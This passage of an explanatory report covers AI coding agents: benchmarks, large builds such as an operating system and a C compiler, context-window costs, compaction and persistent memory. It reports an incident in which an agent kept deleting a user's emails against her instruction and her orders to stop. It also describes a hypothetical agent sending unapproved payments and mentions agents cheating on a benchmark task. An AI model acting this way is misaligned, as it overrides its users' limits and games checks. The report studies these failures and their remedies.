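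The maintainer should refuse the patch and ask for one that uses the supplier's country in both places. More tests would have caught the wrong reminders only if someone had thought to check reminders beforehand. The dependence on the exact spelling of "Harrow" does no harm today, but a reviewer can notice it by reading the code and imagining what will happen to it later.

### What a score on FrontierCode means

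Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure this kind of judgment. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, each spending over 40 hours on every task. The agent gets a short request and the project's general guidelines, and has to infer the rest from the code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain how the grading works:

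1. Hidden tests check whether the change does what the maintainer wanted. If a good solution uses different names from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to it.
2. The project's own build and style checks run.
3. The agent's tests run on the old code, where they have to fail. A test that passes on the faulty code can't have detected the fault.
4. Software checks that the change stays within the right files and a reasonable size.
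5. A language model reads the change and judges its quality against criteria that the maintainer wrote.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse outright any change that fails one. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

One of their tasks resembles the Harrow patch. Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. It repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and then wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The result looks the same on screen, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero even though it behaved perfectly.

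The second version of FrontierCode, from October 2026, has larger changes and 43% more blockers. Cognition also put more weight on thoroughness, for example on whether an agent that has fixed a bug in one place looks for the same bug elsewhere. Here are the results beside those for the tests described above:

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
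| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.6% | 66.4% | – | – | 55.8% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 56.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% | 32.4% |

The share of Fable 5.2's changes that a maintainer would accept is probably higher than its 49.1% score. Solutions that fail any blocker get zero, so the score equals the share that clear every blocker multiplied by the average mark of those solutions. That average can't exceed 100%, so the share must be at least 49.1%. If the average were 85%, the share would be about 58%. By the maintainers' written criteria, Fable 5.2 therefore produces an acceptable change in at least about half of its attempts at these tasks. Maintainers don't read each submission, and a language model makes some of the judgments, so real reviewers might be stricter or more lenient.

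All five models score lowest on FrontierCode 2.0, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of stricter grading, since the tasks differ too. Comparing FrontierCode 1.1 with 2.0 has the same problem, but it does show which models' scores drop most. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so Opus's lead grew from 10 points to 28. Models that look nearly equal on a narrower job can be far apart on a larger one with more unstated requirements.

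### Building a whole system

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it presented an operating system that the model had produced, the software that controls a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. Anthropic reports that an engineer gave the model a short prompt and an empty project folder. Fable 5.2 divided the job among more than a thousand subagents, which worked for eight days. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes them as writing, testing and reviewing code. They tested individual modules and rechecked the results at each stage.

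The resulting operating system starts up on a laptop. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* lists its own kernel (the core that manages the hardware), drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen, an installer and built-in access to Claude. CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026) reports that humans only set the task.

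The coordination is remarkable, since a thousand programmers starting from an empty folder would need more than eight days just to agree on who does what. The result is much weaker evidence of good software, because Anthropic has released neither the code nor an installable copy. CNews points out that outsiders therefore cannot judge how clean or secure the code is, and that even the programming language and the type of laptop are unknown. Anthropic calls the system a prototype, and none of these accounts gives a cost.

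Getting an operating system to start up is also easier than it sounds. msuiche's *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes a run in which an earlier Fable model wrote the core of a kernel, about 5,100 lines, and had it starting up after 38 minutes of active work. Kurtzer's *Ginux* reports on a kernel that a single agent built in eleven days. It can run some unmodified programs made for Linux, the widely used open-source operating system, and can start much of an existing Linux system on top of itself. Kurtzer chose the architecture, the milestones and the conditions that each stage had to meet, so people contributed far more than a prompt. Kurtzer also calls the work a rapid combination of established mechanisms, and notes that the kernel works with few kinds of hardware and that no independent expert has checked its security. If using a thousand subagents helped Anthropic,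 it must have helped with the drivers, windows and installer around the kernel.

The best documented build of this kind is an older experiment at Anthropic, which Carlini described in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. In nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost $20,000, 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three families of processors.

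Slashdot's *Sixteen AI Agents Built a C Compiler From Scratch* reports that the agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, divided the work without a lead agent. Each worked in its own isolated environment and claimed a task by creating a lock file, so that the others would leave it alone. It then added its finished code to a shared Git repository. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests for GCC, the standard open-source compiler.

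The compiler still could not replace GCC. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisation switched off. Carlini tried to fix such weaknesses but only partly succeeded, and new features and fixes often broke something that had worked before.

Between February and November, the number of agents rose from 16 to over 1,000, and the model took over the planning. The operating system may be the greater achievement, but the compiler is better evidence because outsiders could examine it, a compiler expert did, and its faults are public.

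Demonstrations also leave out failed attempts. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, measures how often agents succeed at rebuilding whole programs. An agent has to rebuild each of 25 existing programs without seeing its code, and match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led in June 2026 with a success rate of 56%. It rebuilt a toolkit for biologists of about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours for $251. The researchers think an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

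No model could rebuild any of the largest programs. One run on such a program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Models that did not fully succeed usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. The original programs are open source, so memorized code may have helped the models, though initial checks suggested that it did not explain most of their success.

### Keeping a system in order

Users keep wanting new features, and each one has to fit the existing software. A program is maintainable if someone can understand, repair and extend it without breaking it. An agent that handles one request well may still leave behind code that makes later requests much harder, for example if it adds a special case like the one for Harrow every time a supplier complains.

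*Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tests agents on 69 chains of requests, each with 5 to 15 steps. Each step would take several hours of engineering on its own. The agent starts every step with the code it wrote in the previous steps, so a poor early design decision carries over into later ones. The best of nine leading models solved 18.5% of the chains, and 38 chains were not solved by any model.

Ordinary failures on hard requests could produce this low score even if the agents' code never got worse. Suppose a chain counts as solved only if every step succeeds, and an agent has an 84.5% chance of success at each step. It would then solve about 18.5% of ten-step chains (0.845^10). To test whether agents' own code makes later steps harder, a researcher could give them the same late step twice, once with their own code and once with a clean version by an expert, and compare the success rates.

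Results from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing it to an agent, are more encouraging. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents built up 17 web products modelled on well-known software over 241 feature requests. A second agent then operated each finished product in a browser as a user would, following about 32 test plans per product on average. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their products worked completely. These figures are compatible because a single failed plan means that a product doesn't work completely. If each plan had a separate 2% chance of failing, only about half of the products would pass all 32, so the failures must have clustered in some of them.

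Across three releases of one model family, the share of the public products that worked completely on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of a build fell by more than half. These results are only roughly comparable with those of *Multi-step SWE*, because Catasta's products are all web applications and the testing agent uses them without looking at the code. A product full of special cases can therefore pass every test plan and still be very hard to extend when the next request comes.

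Neither test covers what happens when people take over. A firm may need to repair its invoicing program five years from now, with different staff and a different model, after the tax rules have changed. Agents have not built large systems for long enough to show how those systems age. The compiler's trouble with new features is a warning, though the model that wrote it is several generations old. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed that compiler and was generally impressed. He concluded that design and long-term maintenance become more important when AI automates the writing of code (summarised in Willison, 2026).

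### From programming to every other task

Programming matters to OpenAI's launch line beyond software itself, because of an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever a person does at a computer ends in some change to data, such as a new payment, an edited video or a sent message.
2. For every such change, there is a program that would make it.
3. A sufficiently good model can write any program.
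4. So a sufficiently good model can automate any computer task.

The first two steps are close to true, except for work where the procedure or a person's own involvement matters, as with the director's signature. The third step is the problem, because a model can write any program only in the sense that it can turn a correct specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, into working code. Even when a right program exists, the model may not be able to tell which one it is.

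After a colleague's phone call, the firm owes only half of the Harrow invoice. A beginner could write a program of a few lines to pay either the full amount or half, but programming skill won't reveal that half is correct. Skill can even make the error worse, because a program that applies the wrong rule to three hundred invoices makes three hundred mistakes.

The model could write a program to find the specification, as a defender of the argument might reasonably suggest. The program could search the mailbox, compare the records and send the colleague a question, and good agents already do some of this. But it would still have to decide which email counts, whether two records conflict and whom to ask. If it calls a language model to make these decisions, it will make them about as well as that model does. The agent still has to do the original office job, and the ability to program only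 gives it a better tool for doing so.

The large builds fit this account. People had been writing C compilers for decades, and the agents had demanding tests to pass. A summary of Carlini's experiment, *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, concludes that the method works only when the automatic checks are nearly perfect. In MirrorCode, and when an agent translates a program into another language, the original program serves as the specification because it determines the right output for any input. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 helped to rewrite a service from Python into Rust, and that the new version started about 26 times faster. The clearest case is an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a thousand Fable 5.2 agents converted in 30 hours into a form that a computer can check, because the checker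 accepts only correct proofs.

Strong programmers also fail when the specification is wrong or incomplete. No one could reliably pass the Pylint test without knowing that a function had to be called `get_annotation`. In the office routines that Shepard and Salimans tested, even small models did well once they had hints about which requests to send. The operating system is the hardest case to explain this way, since its specification was a short prompt. But an engineer who asks for a prototype will accept almost any sensible design of windows and login screen, so the prompt could leave out the kind of detail that matters when paying a supplier, such as the exact amount.

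The argument holds for many kinds of jobs. Converting files, reconciling two lists, and replacing an old program with a faster one all have a right answer that software can check, so a model that programs well can automate them even if it is bad at clicking through graphical interfaces. For a job whose requirements are scattered across emails, old records and other people's memories, *AutomationBench* and OSWorld 2.0 are better guides to an agent's chances than Terminal-Bench.

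## The context window as working memory

An agent's working memory is the information it can use at a given moment, such as the goal, the user's conditions, its findings and the state of the work. Most of this has to be in the context window. For example, an agent that finds payment details in an email may need them two hundred steps later, when it fills in the payment.

### How a model uses earlier tokens

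Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design in which each token draws on the tokens before it. In every layer of the model, the transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It then compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of each token so far. The better the match, the more of that token's value *v* goes into the result. This operation is called attention:

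*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), and the result is Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The weights *w* add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. When the invoice agent names the Harrow file, the date and the payment deadline should get high weights, and the text of the other invoices should get low ones.

Adding new tokens doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the server can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. This cache takes a lot of memory. *PACE* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a size of 144 KiB per token for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. That comes to 14.7 GB for 100,000 tokens and 147 GB for a million. The graphics card used in the paper's experiments has 24 GB.

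Psychologists use "working memory" for the information that a person can hold in mind and work with, such as a phone number while dialling it. A context window is similar in that it is limited and tied to the current task. But people can hold only a handful of separate items, while the largest context windows hold a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A window also stores text exactly, including details such as invoice numbers. However, the model uses this text unevenly. It can get a date wrong even when the date is in its input, whereas a person can usually repeat a phone number they have in mind.

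### What a long job costs

Suppose a job takes 300 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context window. At the end, the window contains 600,000 tokens. But the model reads the whole history at every step, so in total it has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 300) tokens, or about 90 million.

Claude Fable 5.1 has a base price of $10 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), so the reading would cost about $900. Anthropic charges much less for cached input, which its servers have already processed. Zeeb's *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (2026) gives this price as $0.25 per million tokens, which lowers the bill to about $23. Processing the 600,000 new tokens for the first time adds at least $6, and the model's output costs extra. Cached input cost four times as much with Fable 5, so the same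 cached reading would have cost $90. Anthropic has since lowered both prices with Fable 5.2, to $8 and $0.20, so the reading now costs about $720 without the cache and $18 with it.

The discount applies only while the beginning of the input stays the same. In all but the first layer, a token's key and value depend on the tokens before it, so if a scaffold deletes an old screenshot to save space, the server has to reprocess everything after it.

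Caching also reduces how much money a scaffold can save by shortening the history. If the scaffold replaced the history with a 10,000-token summary after every 100 steps, the model would read about 32 million tokens instead of 90 million. At Fable 5.1's prices, this would save almost $600 without caching but only about $15 with it. A scaffold may still have to shorten the history because the window is full or because the model performs worse on long inputs.

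### Nominal and usable length

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hard limit on a model's input from the effective context window, the length beyond which the model's reasoning becomes unacceptably poor. The effective window is often much smaller than the hard limit and depends on the task.

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early evidence, which comes from 2024. One study found that models did worse when the crucial information was in the middle of the input, a weakness known as "lost in the middle". On a benchmark called RULER, most models could make good use of no more than about half of their advertised context length.

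Current models are much better at finding information in a long context. The MRCR v2 benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce the answer to one of eight very similar requests hidden in a long conversation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reasoning about what is in a long input is harder. Astra did worse at this than its predecessor in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The leading models did well on several basic tasks, but every model's scores collapsed as the tasks got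 harder.

Qin and colleagues studied what makes long inputs hard, using 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured how much of the text a question depends on, how many sequential reasoning steps it requires, and how widely the evidence is scattered. They measured scatter as dispersion, the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Dispersion is near 0 when the evidence is two dates on the same invoice, and near 1 when it is a rule on the first page and an exception on the last.

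As the texts got longer, scores fell sharply on questions with scattered evidence but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was in one place. Doubling the number of dependent reasoning steps was associated with about as large a drop as doubling the length of the text. These results are correlations from four small or inexpensive models, but they help explain why an agent can find any email in its context window and still make mistakes when a job depends on six of them.

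The best evidence for a stronger model comes from *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four kinds of puzzle, two with inputs of roughly 100,000 and 120,000 tokens. Sol either read everything at once or used a scaffold that let it search the material and run code. The table shows two of the scaffolds.

| Task | Sol alone | With OpenCode | With mini-swe-agent |
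|---|---|---|---|
| Find the 5 people out of 160 who meet every condition | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| Find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the others | 44% | 10% | 100% |
| Find the pairs among 200 programs that do the same thing | 44% | 0% | – |
| Trace an eight-step calculation through 320 records | 94% | 96% | – |
| Average of all four tasks | 60% | 40.5% | 68% |

An answer with 14 of the 15 memos counts as wrong, so a score of 44% doesn't mean that the model overlooked most of the contradictions.

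The two code-related tasks are similar in length but differ greatly in difficulty. Sol almost always succeeded at the calculation, where each result determines what to look for next. Matching the programs required it to work out what each one did and compare it with many near-copies, and no scaffold raised its score on that task above 52%.

### Why keeping the right tokens was not enough

A server that doesn't have enough memory for the full key-value cache has to discard part of it. Most research on this problem has tried to predict which tokens the model will need later. Chatterjee's experiments with PACE suggest that even perfect prediction would not be enough.

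In each session, Qwen3-8B first received definitions for a small payments program, including its data field names, a fee rate, a maximum fee and an exact rounding rule. Later steps added long pieces of unrelated code until the session reached 100,000 tokens. The model then had to write functions that were correct only if they followed the early definitions, and hidden tests checked the results. The cache could hold only 2,048 tokens, about 2% of the session. The server used a plan of the job to identify which tokens later steps would need, and it kept 99.6% of them.

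The code passed 93% of the checks when the definitions came 2,000 tokens before the functions, but only 64% when they came 90,000 tokens before. The answers nearly always included the names and numbers, but the model often applied them wrongly.

Chatterjee traces the problem to the way the model represents position. Many models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the sequence. If *R*ₘ is the rotation for position *m*, then

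⟨*R*ₘ*q*, *R*ₙ*k*⟩ = ⟨*q*, *R*ₙ₋ₘ*k*⟩

so the match between a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* depends on the distance between them. Deleting the tokens in between doesn't reduce that distance, because the remaining tokens keep their old position numbers. A definition from the beginning of the session is still 90,000 positions away, even if only 2,000 tokens are left in the cache.

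PACE renumbers the remaining tokens so that none is more than about 8,000 positions away. With this change, the model passed 97% to 100% of the checks at every distance. In a separate test on new sessions, PACE passed 97%. Renumbering alone passed 63%, as did keeping the right tokens without renumbering them. A standard method, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, passed 42%. PACE also passed every check in sessions of two million tokens.

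These results may not carry over to a model like Astra. Qwen3-8B was built for about 41,000 positions, and the versions without renumbering had to stretch that range fourfold. A model trained on much longer inputs may handle distance better. On a second small model, renumbering had no statistically clear advantage over just keeping the right tokens. PACE also requires a plan that specifies in advance which definitions each step will use. When Qwen3-8B wrote the plan itself, an earlier version of PACE still passed 92% of the checks, but an office job may change in unforeseen ways.

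### When the window fills

A scaffold can respond to a full window in four ways, often in combination. Suppose the agent learned early in a job that the supplier Harrow writes the day before the month:

| Method | What the scaffold does | How the agent can lose the fact about Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Deletes the oldest messages | The fact was in one of those messages |
| Compaction | Replaces the history with a summary | The summary leaves it out |
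| Notes | Lets the model write to a file and read it later | The model never wrote it down, or doesn't open the file |
| Search | Stores the old history and gives the model a search tool | The model doesn't realise that there is anything to look for |

Most long-running agents use compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), they usually start it well before the window is full, because the model performs worse as the input grows. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens and may keep different information each time.

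*KVMem* (2026) explains why no summariser can reliably select what to keep. Because a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can lead to the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between them, the summary isn't enough to answer it. For example, "Harrow invoice entered, payment pending" could describe a job in which the firm owes the full amount, or one in which a colleague's message said that it owes only half.

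The losses are worst for exact details. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes how summaries keep general patterns and drop specific numbers and exceptions. In an extreme test, Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that they would later ask only whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were hardly better than guesses. An ordinary program could have stored the list far more accurately in the same space, so an agent should keep such lists in a file.

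Compaction does little harm to long jobs on several benchmarks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small language models. They set the scaffold to compact the history at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting, but its scores did not change measurably, and neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest setting, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

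Salle and colleagues argue that such tests are an easy case for compaction because the goal never changes and the agent's work is saved on disk. An agent that has forgotten how it wrote a function can open the file, but it can't recover a forgotten instruction that the user gave only in the conversation.

### How a rule disappears

Suppose a user writes, "Enter these 300 invoices and prepare the payments, but don't send any until I've approved them." The job is long enough that the context has to be compacted twice.

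1. After 140 invoices, the model writes the first summary: "Goal: enter 300 invoices and prepare payments. 140 done. Harrow writes the day first. User will review payments. Next: invoice 141." The prohibition has become a remark about what the user is going to do.
2. The agent enters another 150 invoices. Nothing in this work concerns the review.
3. The model writes the second summary: "290 of 300 invoices entered, payments ready. Harrow writes the day first. Next: enter the last ten and complete the payments." The review is gone.
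4. The agent enters the last ten invoices and sends 300 payments.

When the agent sends the payments, nothing in its input forbids them. The model wrote the second summary without access to the user's message. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) expresses this as *S*ₜ = *C*(*S*ₜ₋₁, Δₜ), where each summary *S* is made from the previous summary and the new history Δ. Information missing from one summary can return only if the new history happens to contain it.

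Scaffolds usually keep the full transcript in storage, so in principle the model could summarise the original every time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, at Fable 5's prices, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. The agent would have to do this again for every new request.

In February 2026, something like the invoice example happened to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent began deleting emails and continued while Yue typed orders to stop. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also records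 the case, based on Yue's account.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the incident experimentally with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The agent made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 of the 100 after it. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

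In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories, and on average only 17% survived compaction. That figure is probably too low for a good commercial agent, because it includes simple methods that aren't language models and kept almost nothing, and because many of the inserted instructions had no connection with the surrounding conversation. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real programming sessions, where 81% of the users' conditions survived the next compaction. The summaries lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

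The loss grows over repeated compactions. In Salle and colleagues' program-building task, the agent had three rules against cheating. The first summary left out 0.9 of them on average, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. If every compaction had lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first, almost none would have been left by the tenth, but 1.1 were. The loss was slower partly because the average combines very different models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 of the three rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5, although both had the same scaffold and request to preserve constraints. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

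Since user instructions are usually short, a scaffold can store them separately. Wang and colleagues added a step that extracts the user's conditions and attaches them to each summary, and more than 90% of the conditions then survived. This method wouldn't preserve facts the agent discovers itself, such as Harrow's date format.

### Notes and searchable windows in Codex

OpenAI introduced another remedy in Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, so the scaffold doesn't have to compress the same information repeatedly. If the notes leave out a requirement or a test result, Astra can search for it in the messages and tool outputs from earlier windows. OpenAI released this as an experimental feature in September 2026 and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks.

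In the invoice example, the user's message would still exist word for word, and a search for "payments" would find it. But the agent would have to run that search before sending the money. According to the second summary, the payments are ready, so the agent would have little reason to look for missing information. A scaffold could require a search of the user's messages before every irreversible action, though this would take some time and tokens.

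OpenAI's launch page doesn't compare scores with and without the feature. Salle and colleagues tested a cruder version, in which the scaffold saved the full history to a file and the summary included the file's location. This did not improve any model's results, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Those models were older than Astra, and the tasks rarely required recovering lost instructions, so Codex's search may well do better. Still, the experiment shows that access to the full history isn't enough to make an agent use it well.

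### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, show the effect of working memory most clearly. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people, so an agent that keeps rediscovering the same rule scores poorly.

Before each move in a game, a model can write private reasoning, perhaps working out that a certain switch opens a certain door. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the standard test discarded this reasoning after every move, though GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes. The test software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,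 and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on games that are not public, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard test | Reasoning retained, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
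| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison, 99.9% against 62.7%, uses each version's best score. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high one. The retained version also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum effort, because Astra didn't have to work out each game again on every turn.

Even in the standard test, Astra had some memory, because it could choose notes to carry forward. It developed a shorthand for them, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which records changes to two mechanisms in a game. The score of 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra plays with its own visible notes.

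In the bottom row, Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, which retained reasoning may not explain. If "none" means that Astra wrote no private reasoning, it had little or none to retain, and most of the gain would have to come from how the second set-up handled the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize did not test the two changes separately.

Which score is fairer depends on what it is used for. ARC Prize wants the same test for every developer and thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. But a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking one move ago, so under the standard test the model lacks a kind of memory that the human testers had. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex both use it. The higher score is therefore the better guide to how Astra will perform in those products.

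The model matters a great deal when the scaffold is held constant, so TNW oversimplifies when it concludes that the 99.9% came from the scaffold and not from the model. On the standard test, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3%, though on the public games, which are easier to obtain. The scaffold determines which information is still available at the next step, but what goes into the notes and summaries, and whether that information is applied correctly, depends on the model.

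An agent's working memory therefore depends on the whole system, so a customer can't judge it from the model's name. OpenAI offers retained reasoning and compaction to any developer, but a developer who builds a scaffold without them may get an agent that plays more like the one in the left-hand column.

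## Memory that lasts between tasks

An agent that has spent an afternoon learning how a firm keeps its accounts will have lost it all by morning unless something outside its context window preserved it. Persistent memory is information that an agent saves in one session and uses in a later one. It requires five operations:

1. Saving: deciding what is worth keeping.
2. Storing: putting it somewhere that outlasts the session.
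3. Finding: bringing it back when a task needs it.
4. Revising: changing it when the world changes.
5. Forgetting: removing what is wrong, private or no longer useful.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that research concentrates on how agents accumulate and retrieve information, with less work on how they correct, undo or delete it.

Suppose an agent's notes contain the line "Harrow writes the day first". This stored record becomes a usable memory only if it is in the agent's input when Harrow's next invoice arrives, and the agent applies it to that invoice but not to an American supplier's. An agent might correctly answer "How does Harrow write dates?" and still enter the next invoice wrongly, so a good test of memory has to include a task that depends on the remembered fact. A learned skill is a procedure the agent can repeat, such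 as closing the month's accounts in the right order.

### Five designs

| Design | Saving | Storing | Finding | Revising | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | A person writes a rule | Text file | The scaffold loads the file at the start of a session | A person edits the file | A person deletes the line |
| Agent's notes | The model writes down what seems useful | Text files | The scaffold loads some notes, and the model can open others | The model or a person edits them | Somebody deletes them, or they expire |
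| Searchable store | A model extracts short statements from each session | Database | Software returns the statements most relevant to the request | A new statement replaces the old one or joins it | Software deletes the entry |
| Knowledge graph | A model extracts things and the relations between them | Network of links, such as Harrow → date format → day first | Software follows the links from something in the request | Software ends the old link and adds a new one | Software deletes the link |
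| Changed weights | Software converts each session into numbers | Small additions to the model's weights | No search, because the additions affect every answer | Later sessions change the numbers | Old information fades, but there is no single entry to delete |

Claude Code combines the first two. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, people write rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold loads in full at the start of each session. The scaffold reads the project's main CLAUDE.md again after compaction, so a ban on sending payments written there would survive even if a summary left it out. Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. Claude also writes its own notes, and the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index into every session. Both kinds of memory are only text in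 the model's input, and Claude may fail to follow them. For anything that must always happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model decides.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in Codex. OpenAI's *Memories* tells teams to keep required rules in AGENTS.md and to treat the agent's own memories as a helpful extra. If users turn the memory feature on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then extracts useful information in the background and removes secrets from it. Vaughan's *Persistent Memory for Codex CLI* (2026) surveys add-ons from other developers that provide searchable stores and knowledge graphs.

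GitHub, which hosts software projects, uses a different method for its Copilot agents. An agent saves each fact about a project with citations to the lines of code that support it, according to *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026). Before a later agent uses the fact, it must check that those lines still support it. Copilot also deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation. When a user asks an agent to forget something, the agent only lowers the memory's rating. The user can delete it permanently in GitHub's settings, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*.

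Memory has also spread beyond programming. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for companies, keeps memories in files and logs every change, so a developer can restore an earlier version (Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents*). Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* reports that OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two assistants that keep working after the user closes the app, retain information between tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have features called "dreaming" that revise memories in the background. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *늘 하던대로 할까요?”···‘기억’으로 옮겨간 AI 모델 경쟁* gives the example of a user who plans a holiday in June, which OpenAI's system treats as over in July.

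The coding products and Managed Agents all store their memories outside the model. Memory in the weights is still mainly a research subject.

### How RPMem changes the weights

In September 2026, a team from Fudan University and Alibaba published a system that turns each session into a small change to a model. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, describe three steps:

1. An encoder reads session *t* and compresses it into a block of numbers, *q*ₜ, which has the same size however long the session was.
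2. A small trained network, the gate, combines this block with the memory of all earlier sessions, *h*ₜ₋₁. For each number it computes a value *z*ₜ between 0 and 1, the share of the old memory to keep:

   *h*ₜ = *z*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *z*ₜ)*q*ₜ

3. A decoder converts *h*ₜ into two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, for each part of the model that it adapts. The model then computes with *W* + *γBA* instead of its original weights *W*, where *γ* is a fixed scaling factor.

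The original weights stay as they were, so one model can serve many users, each with their own additions.

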